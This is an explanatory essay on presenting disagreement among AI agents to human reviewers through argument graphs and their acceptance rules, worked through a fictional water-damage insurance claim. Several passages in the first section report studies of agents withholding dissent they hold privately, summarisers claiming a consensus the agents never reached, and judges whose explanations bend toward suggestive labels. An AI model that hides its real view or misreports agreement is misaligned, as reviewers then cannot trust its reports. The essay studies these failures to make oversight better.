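# Making disagreement between AI agents inspectable by non-expert reviewers

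## Why disagreement between AI agents is hard to review

A multi-agent system is a group of AI programs, called agents, that work on one task and exchange messages about it. Each agent runs on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. Its developer gives it a role in ordinary language, such as acting as a software developer or looking for weaknesses in the other agents' proposals. Some developers run every agent on the same model, while others mix models from several companies. Developers hope the agents will catch one another's mistakes. In the standard arrangement, called multi-agent debate, the agents answer a question separately, read one another's answers, and then answer again.

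AI agents often disagree, and a person then has to judge the dispute. That person may know the subject well, like a doctor or claims handler, or not at all, and has probably never studied formal logic. Argumentation frameworks, which come from a branch of AI research older than language models, record the dispute for this reviewer as a graph. Points represent arguments, arrows show which arguments attack or support others, and fixed rules determine which arguments to accept.

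### A disputed claim for water damage

Three agents advise an insurer on a claim for water damage in a flat. The first recommends paying because photos show a burst pipe. The second objects that a report dated the damp to March, before the policy began. The third answers that that report is about another flat.

The case is fictional, but insurers run similar systems. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which passes simple claims through seven agents with separate tasks, including coverage checks and fraud detection. A human employee makes the final payout decision.

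As a graph, the dispute has three nodes and two links:

| Node | Argument | Link |
|---|---|---|
| A | The insurer should pay, because photos show a burst pipe. | none |
| B | The damage is older than the policy, because a report dated the damp to March. | attacks A |
| C | The March report concerns another flat. | attacks B |

C → B → A

An *argument* is a claim together with any reason the speaker gives for it, and each argument is one node. An *attack* is a directed link from one argument to another, meaning that anyone who accepts the first has a reason to doubt the second, as with B and A. A *support* is a directed link meaning that the first argument counts in favour of the second. The example has no supports, but if the file also held a plumber's invoice for replacing the pipe, "a plumber replaced the pipe" would be a fourth node with a support link to A. An *argument graph* is any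 diagram of arguments and the links between them, with or without formal rules.

C only removes an objection and takes no position on whether to pay. This is easy to see in the graph, but contributions like this tend to be left out once someone asks the agents for a final answer.

People diagrammed arguments long before language models produced them. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin split an argument into a claim, the data behind it and a warrant that licenses the step from data to claim, with optional parts for backing, qualification and rebuttal. In the insurance case, the photos are data, and the unspoken warrant is that the policy covers burst pipes. Thirty years later, Jeff Conklin and Michael Begeman built gIBIS, a program in which design teams mapped issues, rival positions on each issue, and arguments for or against those positions. The teams still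 had to reach the verdict themselves. In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung supplied rules for determining which arguments a person can accept together, based only on which arguments attack which, regardless of their content.

### What votes, judges and debates leave out

Most multi-agent systems use something much simpler than a graph. *MALLM* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025), an open-source toolkit for running debates between agents, sorts the ways of reaching a final answer into three families. Under consensus, the agents talk until enough of them back one solution, which can mean more than half, more than 66%, or all of them. Under voting, they debate for a fixed number of rounds, three by default, and then vote, rank the solutions or spread points across them. Under a judge protocol, one agent reviews all the solutions and picks one or writes its own.

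If the insurer's agents vote two to one for payment, the reviewer learns the count but nothing about the March report. A count can also hide an inconsistency. Now suppose payment requires both that a pipe burst and that the damage began after the policy did. One agent accepts both. Another accepts the burst pipe but thinks the damage began before the policy did. The third accepts the date but blames a leaking roof. A majority accepts each requirement, but a majority also votes against paying. Voting on each requirement and voting on payment both look reasonable, yet here they give opposite results from the same opinions. *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) analyses this pattern, which Kornhauser named in 1992. A reviewer who sees only the final count can't tell that it has happened.

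The count also overstates how many separate opinions there are. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families label 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority label of 100 people. The models tended to fail on the same items. A standard formula turns that overlap into a number of effectively independent votes:

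n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of 0.391 are worth only 2.18 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. The judges were models that are now at least a generation old, so the exact figure may have changed. Still, a reviewer who sees a 9–0 vote should probably treat it as closer to two people agreeing.

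A judge model could in principle do better, since it can weigh reasons, but its output may not include any. The baseline judge in *Minority Sentinel* (2026) reads the complete debate transcript and is told to go by the quality of reasoning and ignore the vote count, but it outputs only an answer. Asking the judge to explain itself helps less than one would hope. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) showed five small models pairs of summaries with the same content and varied the labels indicating which kind of software had written each one. The explanations changed a good deal even when the verdict stayed the same. Rewording alone isn't a problem, so the more telling measure is how often the explanation leaned towards whatever the label suggested. This happened about 43% of the time for the worst model and 10% or less for three of the five. Larger judges may well be steadier,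 but a reviewer can't tell from one fluent explanation whether the judge that wrote it was steady.

The best available evidence suggests that fixed rounds of debate mostly remove disagreement rather than bring out the reasons for it. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) asked seven models from seven providers whether pieces of code were correct, first separately and then in three rounds in which each model saw the others' verdicts and excerpts of their reasoning. On the 291 items where every model gave a readable verdict throughout, one round raised unanimity from 39.5% to 95.2%. Accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the debate, the panel got 24 items wrong, and the vote was split on 16 of those, which would have warned a reviewer. After the third round, the panel was unanimous on all 22 items it got wrong.

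Persuasion accounted for little of the rise in unanimity. Telling the models to take a second look, without showing them the others' responses, produced about 80% of it. Showing them the others' verdicts without reasons brought it to 91.5%, and adding the reasons contributed only 4.3 percentage points. The 291 items lean towards easy cases because unreadable verdicts were more common on contested ones, so the numbers for hard cases could be different.

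Many systems finish with a written summary, which can describe an agreement that the agents never reached. In *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*, Masłowski and Chudziak (2026) simulated a crisis committee whose members had conflicting information, had a model summarise the debate, and used a stronger model to check each sentence of the summary against the record. In high-conflict debates, on average, only 29% of the sentences were supported. The test was severe because the summariser's instructions pushed for consensus and gave it no way to report that there was none, and the result depends on the checking model's judgement. The researchers also showed 33 people, mostly students and graduates from technical fields, the raw debates and two prose reports on each. For a deadlocked debate, 75.8% judged the report that stated the deadlock more faithful to the evidence than the ordinary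 summary, even though two-thirds found the ordinary summaries more fluent and diplomatic.

A conscientious reviewer might ignore all of these and read the transcript. It's long, for one thing. It also contains only what the agents chose to state. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, put the same question to each agent in public and in private, and counted it as withholding dissent when it had privately disagreed with the majority and then stated the majority's answer anyway. In their model, discussion can rescue a team from a wrong majority only if the rate of withholding stays below a critical value:

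c* = γ / (γ + a)

Here γ is the net rate at which agents who meet dissent move to the right answer, and a is the rate at which agents who go along with the majority also adopt its answer in private. With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the threshold c* is about 0.55, so a team whose agents withhold more than 55% of their dissent can't recover from a wrong answer. Across the models tested, teams further above their own threshold did gain less from discussion.

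Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, examined models' internal states while scripted peers insisted on wrong answers to questions such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located". In three of four models, agents that gave in still had a readable internal trace of the right country (Spain, in this example), though nobody had mentioned it. Agents can also accept a false answer without endorsing it publicly. When Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, planted adversarial agents in a group, the other agents gave the false answer in private far more often than they endorsed it in the chat.

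A graph can't fix this by itself, because it can't show an objection that no agent voiced. Shu advises running any outside check before the agents see one another's answers, which suggests building the graph from those first answers as well. But argument C exists only because one agent read another's objection and replied to it. A useful record therefore has to include both the exchange and the opening statements as they were before the exchange weakened them.

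### Which disagreements evidence can settle

Some disputes would remain even with a perfect record. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (November 2026), Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish disagreements about facts, plans, priorities and values. They argue that uncertainty about a fact calls for inquiry, competing proposals call for deliberation, and conflicting interests may need negotiation. Their text is part of a report on agentic AI by the research community around the conference on Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems (AAMAS).

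All of these disagreements can arise in the insurance case. The agents may disagree about a fact, such as which flat the March report describes, and someone can settle that by opening the report. They may also disagree about a plan, such as whether to pay now or send a surveyor first, where the answer depends on cost and delay as well as evidence. If the file is still unclear after that, they may differ over whether to approve a doubtful claim. No document in the file can settle this, because one agent puts more weight on prompt help for people with water damage and the other on keeping premiums down for everyone else.

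A vote treats all of these alike. Mirsky and colleagues point out that people can legitimately rank values differently, and that a single recommendation can hide whose priorities prevailed. They raise a related objection to fixing the number of rounds, which gives no principled way to tell when a conversation has achieved its purpose.

Mirsky and colleagues argue that argumentation makes the disagreement itself available for inspection. The rules for resolving attacks are explicit, some versions can represent support and differences in values, and a user can challenge an assumption and see how the conclusion changes. They caution that the formal guarantees hold only to the extent that the arguments extracted from the agents' text are accurate and complete, so they want interfaces that keep links to the evidence and let users correct premises and relations. Their position paper gives good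 reasons to expect that graphs would help reviewers, but it reports no experiment of its own to show that they do.

### Reading, checking and challenging

*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) sketches a system in which a language model proposes arguments and the links between them, and a separate program applies the formal rules. Each argument keeps a pointer to the passage it came from. If a doctor adds that the patient has a condition that rules out the recommended drug, the program recomputes the result, which may reverse the recommendation. The paper also raises the questions of how easily people can find and correct mistakes in a graph, and whether doing so takes longer than working without the system. These are the right questions, but they combine abilities that a person can have separately, such as finding a mistake and correcting it.

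*Reading* a graph means working out why its conclusion holds. In the insurance case, the reader sees that C defeats B, which leaves A with no standing objection. *Checking* a graph means noticing that it is wrong. For example, the reviewer opens the March report and finds the claimant's own address on it, or discovers that an agent raised a policy exclusion that never reached the graph. *Challenging*, or contesting, a graph means changing or objecting to part of it so that the rules recompute the conclusion. If the reviewer adds the address as an argument against C, B becomes a standing objection to A again, and the advice to pay no longer holds.

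A reviewer can read an argument graph correctly and still approve a bad payment, because the graph can look just as orderly with a false argument in it. Another reviewer can spot the false argument but not know which link to change. Tests of whether people understand a graph are therefore weak evidence of whether they catch its errors, and experiments in which people judge prose debates between models don't test graph reading at all.

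How hard a disagreement is to review also depends on the reviewer. A *lay reviewer* has no training in the subject matter or in argumentation theory. A *professional reviewer*, such as a doctor or lawyer, is an expert in the subject matter but also has no training in argumentation theory. For example, an experienced claims handler may know that damp in a neighbouring flat often comes through a shared wall. That would make the March report relevant after all, so the handler would see that C is a weaker reply than it looks. A lay reviewer with the same graph has only the nodes and the linked documents to go on.

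## Attack graphs and the rules for accepting arguments

In the insurance dispute, most people would still accept the advice to pay, because C answers the only objection to it. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, turned that kind of judgement into a calculation. He started from an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best", and his theory determines which arguments to accept when many attack one another.

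An argumentation framework is a pair:

AF = (Args, Att)

The calculation uses only two sets. Args is a set of arguments, and Att is a set of ordered pairs of those arguments, where (x, y) means that x attacks y. For the insurance dispute, Args = {A, B, C} and Att = {(C, B), (B, A)}.

A *semantics* is the rule that computes from such a graph which arguments to accept, and an *extension* is a set of arguments that the semantics allows a person to accept together. The semantics that Dung proposed all use three definitions:

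- A set is *conflict-free* if no member attacks a member. {A, C} is conflict-free and {A, B} is not.
- A set *defends* an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. {C} defends A, because C attacks B.
- A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.

{A} is conflict-free but not admissible, because B attacks A and nothing in the set attacks B. The admissible sets here are {C}, {A, C} and the empty set, which is always admissible because it contains no arguments to defend.

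### The grounded extension

The most cautious of Dung's semantics accepts only what a person can't reasonably avoid accepting. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, give a procedure for it that anyone can carry out with a pencil:

1. Accept every argument that has no attackers.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers are all rejected, and go back to step 2.
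4. Stop when a round changes nothing. Any argument still without a label is undecided.

The accepted arguments form the *grounded extension*. In the insurance case nothing attacks C, so C goes in. C attacks B, so B is out. B was A's only attacker, so A goes in, and the grounded extension is {A, C}. In symbols, if F(S) is the set of arguments that S defends, the procedure starts from E₀ = ∅ and repeats

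Eₖ₊₁ = F(Eₖ)

until the set stops growing. Here E₁ = {C}, E₂ = {A, C} and E₃ is the same as E₂. Every graph has exactly one grounded extension.

A's return to acceptance after C defeats its attacker is called *reinstatement*. The rule requires no further reason to pay.

Baroni and colleagues point out that the defence of any argument in the grounded extension always goes back to arguments that have no attackers. A reviewer with five minutes for this graph should therefore use them to check C, because nobody has challenged it and both other verdicts depend on it.

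### When two agents disagree about the report

Suppose a fourth agent reads the file and adds argument D: the March report is about this flat. C and D can't both be true, so each attacks the other.

D ⇄ C → B → A

Every argument now has an attacker, so the procedure accepts nothing in step 1 and stops. This leaves the grounded extension empty and all four arguments undecided.

A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that isn't part of any larger admissible set, so a person who accepts it can't consistently accept any further argument. This graph has two, {A, C} and {B, D}, and each is a complete account of the case. In {A, C}, the report is about another flat, the objection fails and the insurer should pay. In {B, D}, the report is about this flat and the damage is older than the policy. The set {A, D} is conflict-free, but neither argument in it attacks B, so on this graph someone who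 thinks the report is about this flat can't consistently recommend payment.

The two accounts disagree about all four arguments, but the reviewer only needs to investigate the dispute between C and D. Whether A is accepted depends on B, and B depends on C, while C and D depend only on each other. Suppose the reviewer finds the claimant's address on the report. This adds a new argument, E, which attacks C and has no attacker of its own. The procedure accepts E, rejects C, accepts D and B, and rejects A. If the address is a neighbour's, E attacks D instead, and the result is {A, C, E}. In either case, the reviewer can settle the dispute by checking one page to see which flat the report describes, without re-examining the burst pipe.

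The reviewer can see this from the arrows. If the screen showed only "undecided" beside each of the four arguments, the reviewer would not know where to start. But the flat is the deciding question only among the arguments on the graph.

Language-model agents have already produced graphs of this kind. *Rashomon Memory* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) describes a prototype in which three agents interpret the same dealings with a business client, one concerned with the relationship, one with risk and one with finance. Each agent can attack the others' interpretations, and a separate program computes the grounded extension. When the researchers asked about current risk exposure, the risk agent attacked both others and neither attacked it, so the grounded extension contained only its interpretation. When they asked how to prepare for a quarterly review, every agent attacked both others, so the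 grounded extension was empty. The system then presented all three positions with the grounds for each attack instead of choosing one.

That seems to be the right behaviour, although the demonstration covered only four questions and no users tested it. Sadowski and Chudziak also concede that simpler rules would often give the same results with only three agents. The more serious limitation is that a language model generated all the attacks, so whether the system reports a deadlock depends on how readily the model generates them.

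### What cycles do

If the grounded procedure leaves an argument in a finite graph undecided, one can trace the attacks back from it to a cycle. C and D form a cycle of two. In a simple ring with an even number of arguments, accepting every other one gives a consistent position, and there are two ways to do this.

Rings with an odd number of arguments behave differently. Suppose a plumber says the caretaker is unreliable, the caretaker says the neighbour is, and the neighbour says the plumber is. A reader who accepts the plumber's statement has to reject the caretaker's. But then nothing rules out the neighbour's statement, which attacks the plumber's. No statement can defend itself against its attacker, so the only admissible set is the empty one, and both the grounded and the preferred semantics accept nothing.

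This is a little odd. Two witnesses who accuse each other produce two alternatives to consider, while three who accuse each other in a ring produce none. *CF2 semantics* removes the difference. It works through the graph in stages:

1. Divide the graph into groups within which one can get from any argument to any other by following the arrows. An argument that lies on no cycle with others forms a group by itself.
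2. Start with the groups that receive no attacks from outside. In each, choose a conflict-free set that is as large as possible, in the sense that adding any other member of the group would create a conflict.
3. Delete every argument in the later groups that a chosen argument attacks.
4. Repeat with what remains, dividing it into groups again if the deletions have broken any apart.

Each way of making the choices gives one CF2 extension. The ring of witnesses has three, each containing a single statement.

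The choice of semantics can change the advice. Suppose the only objection to paying is that the tenant left a tap running, and all three witnesses also deny this. Under CF2, the objection fails whichever witness one believes, so payment is accepted. Under preferred semantics, no witness's account is accepted, so both the objection and the payment remain undecided.

CF2 gets this result by not requiring an extension to defend its arguments against attack. The extension that contains the plumber's statement includes nothing that counters the neighbour's attack on it. CF2 can also give strange results for longer rings. For a ring of six, preferred semantics gives the two obvious alternatives of three arguments each, and CF2 adds three more, each containing just two arguments from opposite sides of the ring. CF2 is still worth considering because Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Technical report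 of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, found that it and grounded semantics predicted people's judgements better than four other semantics did.

### Cautious and permissive acceptance

When a graph has several extensions, a reviewer needs a rule for deciding whether to accept a given argument. *Sceptical* acceptance requires the argument to be in every extension, while *credulous* acceptance requires it to be in at least one.

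Sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics can include arguments that the grounded extension leaves out. Two rival claims could replace C in the original dispute. C₁ is that the March report is about the flat upstairs, and C₂ is that it is about the flat next door. They attack each other, and both attack B. Every argument now has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. The preferred extensions are {A, C₁} and {A, C₂}. A is in both, so it is sceptically accepted, and the insurer can pay without finding out which neighbour the report concerns. This reasoning is sound only if the two claims cover all the possibilities. If the report might be about the claimant's own flat and no agent has suggested it, both extensions could be wrong.

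| Graph | Grounded | Preferred | CF2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C attacks B, B attacks A | {A, C} | {A, C} | {A, C} |
| The same, with C and D attacking each other | empty | {A, C} and {B, D} | {A, C} and {B, D} |
| C₁ and C₂ attack each other and B, B attacks A | empty | {A, C₁} and {A, C₂} | {A, C₁} and {A, C₂} |
| Three witnesses attack one another in a ring | empty | empty | one for each witness |

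The grounded extension is appealing for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as a large payment, but it is easy to block. D left the whole case undecided by contradicting C, and would have done so even if the agent had given no reason.

Credulous acceptance is a poor basis for a decision. In the graph with D, it accepts both "pay" and the objection to paying, since each is in some preferred extension. A list of credulously accepted arguments would mislead people unless it showed which ones can be accepted together. Credulous acceptance is better suited to deciding which arguments still deserve attention. If an argument is in no preferred extension, it has no consistent defence in the current graph, and the reviewer can set it aside until someone adds a new argument or attack.

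Even an argument that cannot be accepted can affect which others are. Suppose we add an argument X to the graph with D, where X attacks D and C attacks X. D can be defended against C but not against X, because the only argument that attacks X is C, which also attacks D. The set {B, D} is therefore no longer admissible, and {A, C} is the only preferred extension. Adding X settles the case in favour of payment, even though that extension rejects X.

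*An argumentation semantics for rational human evaluation of arguments* (Cramer and van der Torre, 2023) proposes the principle that deleting an argument should change nothing if every extension attacks it. Grounded semantics satisfies this principle, but preferred and CF2 semantics don't. The paper introduces a variant of CF2, called SCF2, that does. The principle probably matters more for AI agents than for people, since a language model can easily produce throwaway arguments.

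Whatever rule a system uses, the reviewer should be able to tell "rejected" from "undecided". In the original graph, B is rejected because C, which is accepted, attacks it. After D is added, B is undecided, and the sensible response is to open the report. A display with only "accepted" and "not accepted" would show B as "not accepted" both times. The rules also don't determine whether the insurer should pay or wait while a claim is undecided. That depends on who has to prove what, which the policy and the law determine.

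### When the audience's values decide

The answer to the quarterly-review question in *Rashomon Memory* depended on what the team cared about most, so no document could have settled it. Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* deals with disputes like this. In one of its examples, one person wants to raise income tax to promote equality, and another opposes the increase on the grounds that enterprise deserves its reward. The arguments conflict, but neither person has any reason to withdraw. Each can grant that the other has a point and still rank equality and enterprise differently.

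A *value-based framework* labels each argument with the value it promotes and adds an audience's ranking of the values. An attack from x on y succeeds unless the audience ranks y's value above x's, so it also succeeds when the values are the same or the audience has no preference between them. The rest of the calculation uses only the successful attacks.

The insurer's choice between prompt help and low premiums, when the file stays unclear, fits this form:

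| Argument | Value | Link |
|---|---|---|
| H: Pay now, because the family can't live in a soaked flat. | prompt help | attacks W |
| W: Wait for a surveyor, because paying doubtful claims raises everyone's premiums. | low premiums | attacks H |

Without values, this is the same deadlock as C and D. For an audience that puts prompt help first, W's attack on H fails, H's attack on W succeeds, and the only preferred extension is {H}. For an audience that puts low premiums first, the only preferred extension is {W}. Both audiences have correctly applied the same rules to the same graph. A reviewer who sees this can stop looking for further evidence and ask whose ranking the company has agreed to follow.

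A full ranking of the values breaks every ring that contains more than one value. Bench-Capon shows that such a ring has exactly one preferred extension, which isn't empty. The ranking can't break a ring in which every argument promotes the same value.

Some conclusions hold under every ranking of values. In Bench-Capon's main example, Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident and takes some from the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out. Hal's defence is that a person may use someone else's property to save their own life, and that nobody should die because they are too poor to pay. The arguments against him are that he must replace what he took, and that he has put Carla's life at risk.

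Hal has to replace the insulin whether the audience ranks life above property or property above life. Ranking life first doesn't protect him from the arguments about the danger to Carla, because those arguments also appeal to life. But if Carla is a pharmacist who doesn't need the insulin herself, the argument about her safety no longer applies, and whether Hal owes her anything depends on the ranking. A change in the facts can therefore determine whether a difference in values matters.

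Bench-Capon treats factual arguments as free of values and lets them defeat any argument, however an audience ranks its values. This prevents an audience from dismissing an inconvenient fact as a low priority. But someone still has to decide which arguments are factual. For example, "Doubtful claims are usually fraudulent" sounds like a fact, and if an agent entered it as one, no ranking could override it.

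Circumstances can also determine whether an attack succeeds. In *From Contexts to Values*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) study frameworks in which the same attack may succeed under one regulation, or at one stage of a procedure, and fail at another. For example, the objection that a claimant reported damage late might defeat the claim under one policy but be irrelevant under another. They find that rankings of values can seldom reproduce such patterns, and do so less often as the number of contexts grows. A system for real insurance files would probably need to represent both contexts and values.

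### What the abstraction leaves out

Dung's calculation uses only the arrows, so the grounded extension would still be {A, C} if someone replaced the text of A, B and C but kept the arrows. This is why the same rules work for insurance, medicine and tax.

Attack graphs and their acceptance rules also ignore the quality of arguments. In *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024) gave people a chain of three arguments with the same shape as the insurance case. The first states that it won't rain today. The second predicts rain because there are clouds, and the third replies that they are cumulus clouds, which don't produce rain. Dung's semantics accepts the first argument, although nobody has given a reason for it. Unattacked arguments are treated the same whether they have no evidence or a signed report behind them. Few participants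 rated the arguments as reinstatement requires, and the lack of support for the first argument might make someone hesitate to accept it. Numerical strengths are one way to represent differences in quality.

Cramer and van der Torre defend the abstraction by arguing that anyone who finds a flaw inside an argument can state it as a new argument that attacks the old one, and anyone who disagrees can attack that in turn. Every argument is therefore open to criticism, and the criticisms are recorded. This is a good defence for disputes among attentive people, but it is weaker for a graph that AI agents produced, because it works only if somebody notices the flaw.

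The defence also depends on how people word the arguments. The claims handler, who knows that damp often spreads through a shared wall, agrees with C that the March report concerns another flat but denies that this defeats B. The flaw is in the arrow from C to B, which Dung's framework gives no way to attack. If the handler adds "damp spreads through the shared wall" as an attack on C, the procedure rejects C, which looks like a denial of something the handler believes. If C instead reads "the March report concerns another flat, so it tells us nothing about this one", the handler can attack the inference without disputing the fact. Prakken and de Winter, in *Abstraction in Argumentation*, warn more generally that models tend to be ad hoc when people draw abstract graphs directly from examples, with no theory of what is inside an argument or what makes something an attack.

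Such choices also arise when a program draws the arrows. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) uses grounded semantics to sort evidence for fact-checking. A model identifies pairs of passages that contradict each other, and the program draws an attack from the more credible passage to the less credible one. In all six test settings, filtering the evidence with the grounded extension produced more accurate answers than giving the model all the retrieved evidence.

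The same design would hide close calls, which matter most to a human reviewer. Attacks always run from higher to lower credibility, so there are no cycles and the procedure never leaves an argument undecided. If C scored 0.81 and D scored 0.80, D would lose, and the reviewer wouldn't see that the case had been close. If their scores were equal, the program would draw no attack between them, and the grounded extension could contain both the claim that the report is about this flat and the claim that it isn't.

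## Graphs with support and numerical strengths

An attack graph gives the photos of the burst pipe no role of their own, because they are part of argument A. A *quantitative bipolar argumentation framework* (QBAF) can give such evidence a separate node. It is "bipolar" because it has links for support as well as attack, and "quantitative" because every argument has a numerical strength. Formally, it has four parts:

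QBAF = (Args, Att, Supp, τ)

Args and Att are the sets of arguments and attacks, as before. Supp is the set of pairs (x, y) in which x supports y, and no pair can belong to both Att and Supp. The function τ gives each argument a *base score* from 0 to 1, which is its strength before accounting for its attackers and supporters. A *gradual semantics* then accounts for them to compute each argument's *final strength*, σ. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) interprets a strength of 0 as total rejection, 1 as total acceptance, and values in between as degrees of acceptance.

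For the insurance dispute, the photos move out of A into a new argument, P:

| Node | Argument | Link | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The insurer should pay. | none | 0.5 |
| P | Photos show a burst pipe. | supports A | 0.6 |
| B | The damage is older than the policy, because a report dated the damp to March. | attacks A | 0.8 |
| C | The March report concerns another flat. | attacks B | 0.7 |

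The scores are invented for the example. A starts at 0.5 so that the calculation begins with no leaning either way.

Most current systems that build argument graphs with language models use QBAFs. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024), a model writes arguments for and against a claim and states its confidence in each, and a separate program then computes the claim's final strength. The format suits language models because they readily produce reasons on both sides and can attach a number to each. It also suits questions with no clear-cut answer, such as whether to drink milk when you have a cough. The program always computes the same strength from the same graph, so the graph determines the verdict, whereas the reasoning a model writes out before answering is not guaranteed to determine its answer.

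Others have since applied the design to new tasks. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) mentions a version for forecasting, and *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) uses QBAFs to assess summaries of debates. Han and colleagues, whose fact-checking program used the grounded extension, also built a QBAF system in which each agent argues from the position of one speaker in a debate.

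### DF-QuAD

*Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) names DF-QuAD and quadratic energy as two of the most popular gradual semantics. DF-QuAD comes from work on engineering design. Design teams were already mapping issues and positions much as gIBIS users did, but they had little automated help in reaching a decision. An earlier algorithm, QuAD, provided that help, but the strengths it computed could jump suddenly. An argument with strong attackers and no supporter could have a strength of 0, then rise to a fairly high value when someone added one very weak supporter. In *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*, Rago, Toni and colleagues designed DF-QuAD to remove these jumps.

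The calculation for one argument has three steps:

1. Combine the final strengths v₁, …, vₙ of its attackers into a total attack, vₐ = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ). With no attackers, vₐ = 0.
2. Combine its supporters into a total support, vₛ, with the same formula.
3. Adjust the base score v₀ by the difference:

σ = v₀ − v₀(vₐ − vₛ) if vₐ ≥ vₛ

σ = v₀ + (1 − v₀)(vₛ − vₐ) if vₛ > vₐ

An argument's strength moves from its base score toward 1 if support exceeds attack, and toward 0 if attack exceeds support. The difference between support and attack is the fraction of that distance it moves. For example, if support exceeds attack by 0.36, the strength moves 36% of the way from the base score to 1.

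The program starts with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters, which keep their base scores. Here those are C (0.7) and P (0.6). It then works towards the claim:

σ(B) = 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.24

σ(A) = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.24) = 0.68

Without the third agent's reply, B keeps its full 0.8:

σ(A) = 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.40

If the insurer pays whenever the claim's strength reaches 0.5, it pays in the first case and refuses in the second. C weakens the objection and so raises the claim's strength by 0.28, which is a graded form of reinstatement.

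DF-QuAD gives odd results at extreme strengths. An attacker with a strength of 1 brings the total attack to 1 by itself, so the other attackers no longer matter (Potyka 2018, *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems*). Amgoud and Ben-Naim's *Weighted Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* describes a "big jump" problem. An argument with a base score of 0.10 and one supporter at 0.99 ends up at 0.991, which is stronger than the supporter and almost certain, even if the argument is a fallacy.

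### Quadratic energy

Potyka's alternative, the quadratic energy model, uses a picture from physics. Supporters push an argument's strength towards 1, attackers push it towards 0, and the base score pulls it back like gravity. The final strength is the point at which these forces balance. For each argument, the model first subtracts the attackers' total strength from the supporters':

E = (sum of supporters' strengths) − (sum of attackers' strengths)

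It then passes the result through a function that stays below 1 however large the imbalance becomes:

h(x) = x² / (1 + x²) for x > 0, and 0 otherwise

σ = v₀ + (1 − v₀) × h(E) if E > 0

σ = v₀ − v₀ × h(−E) if E ≤ 0

In the insurance case, C attacks B with a strength of 0.7, and h(0.7) is about 0.33, so B loses about a third of its strength and falls to 0.54. For the claim, E is then 0.6 − 0.54 = 0.06. Squaring 0.06 gives 0.0036, so the claim hardly moves from 0.5.

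| Argument | DF-QuAD, with C | DF-QuAD, without C | Quadratic energy, with C | Quadratic energy, without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, the March report | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| P, the photos | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A, the claim | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Under quadratic energy, the claim's strength with the reply is 0.502 before rounding, so the two semantics lead to the same decisions. But the reply looks decisive under DF-QuAD, while under quadratic energy the case looks close with or without it.

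DF-QuAD seems to suit this dispute better than quadratic energy does. If it were certain that the March report concerned another flat, C would have a strength of 1 and the report would be no evidence about this one. DF-QuAD would then reduce B to 0, whereas quadratic energy would leave it at 0.40. For arguments that express opinions, it may make more sense that no single attack can reduce an argument's strength to 0. Amgoud and Ben-Naim call this property *resilience* and treat it as optional, because it suits only some kinds of argument.

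Quadratic energy has the advantage over DF-QuAD of being what *Argumentation for Common Ground* calls *strictly monotonic*. Roughly, strengthening an attacker always has some effect under quadratic energy, but under DF-QuAD it has none if another attacker is already at full strength.

### When two agents submit the same argument

Suppose the third agent never replied, so the claim stands at 0.40 under DF-QuAD and the insurer is about to refuse. A fourth agent now looks at the same photos and submits the same supporting argument, again with a base score of 0.6. If the system counts it as a new node, total support rises from 0.6 to

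vₛ = 1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.6) = 0.84

and the claim rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.84 − 0.8) = 0.52. The insurer now pays, although nobody has learned anything new about the flat.

The formula has the same form as the probability that at least one of two independent events occurs, so it is reasonable for separate pieces of evidence, such as the photos and a plumber's invoice, but not for two mentions of the same photos. Agents are likely to repeat one another, particularly when they run on the same model and read the same file. Kohli's judges made overlapping errors even across model families.

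Quadratic energy is more vulnerable to repetition. It adds the supporters' strengths together without an upper limit, while DF-QuAD never lets total support exceed 1. Without C, the claim's final strength depends on the number of copies of P as follows:

| Copies of P | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

The attack graphs in the previous section don't have this weakness. One accepted attacker is enough to defeat an argument there, so adding a second copy of C changes nothing.

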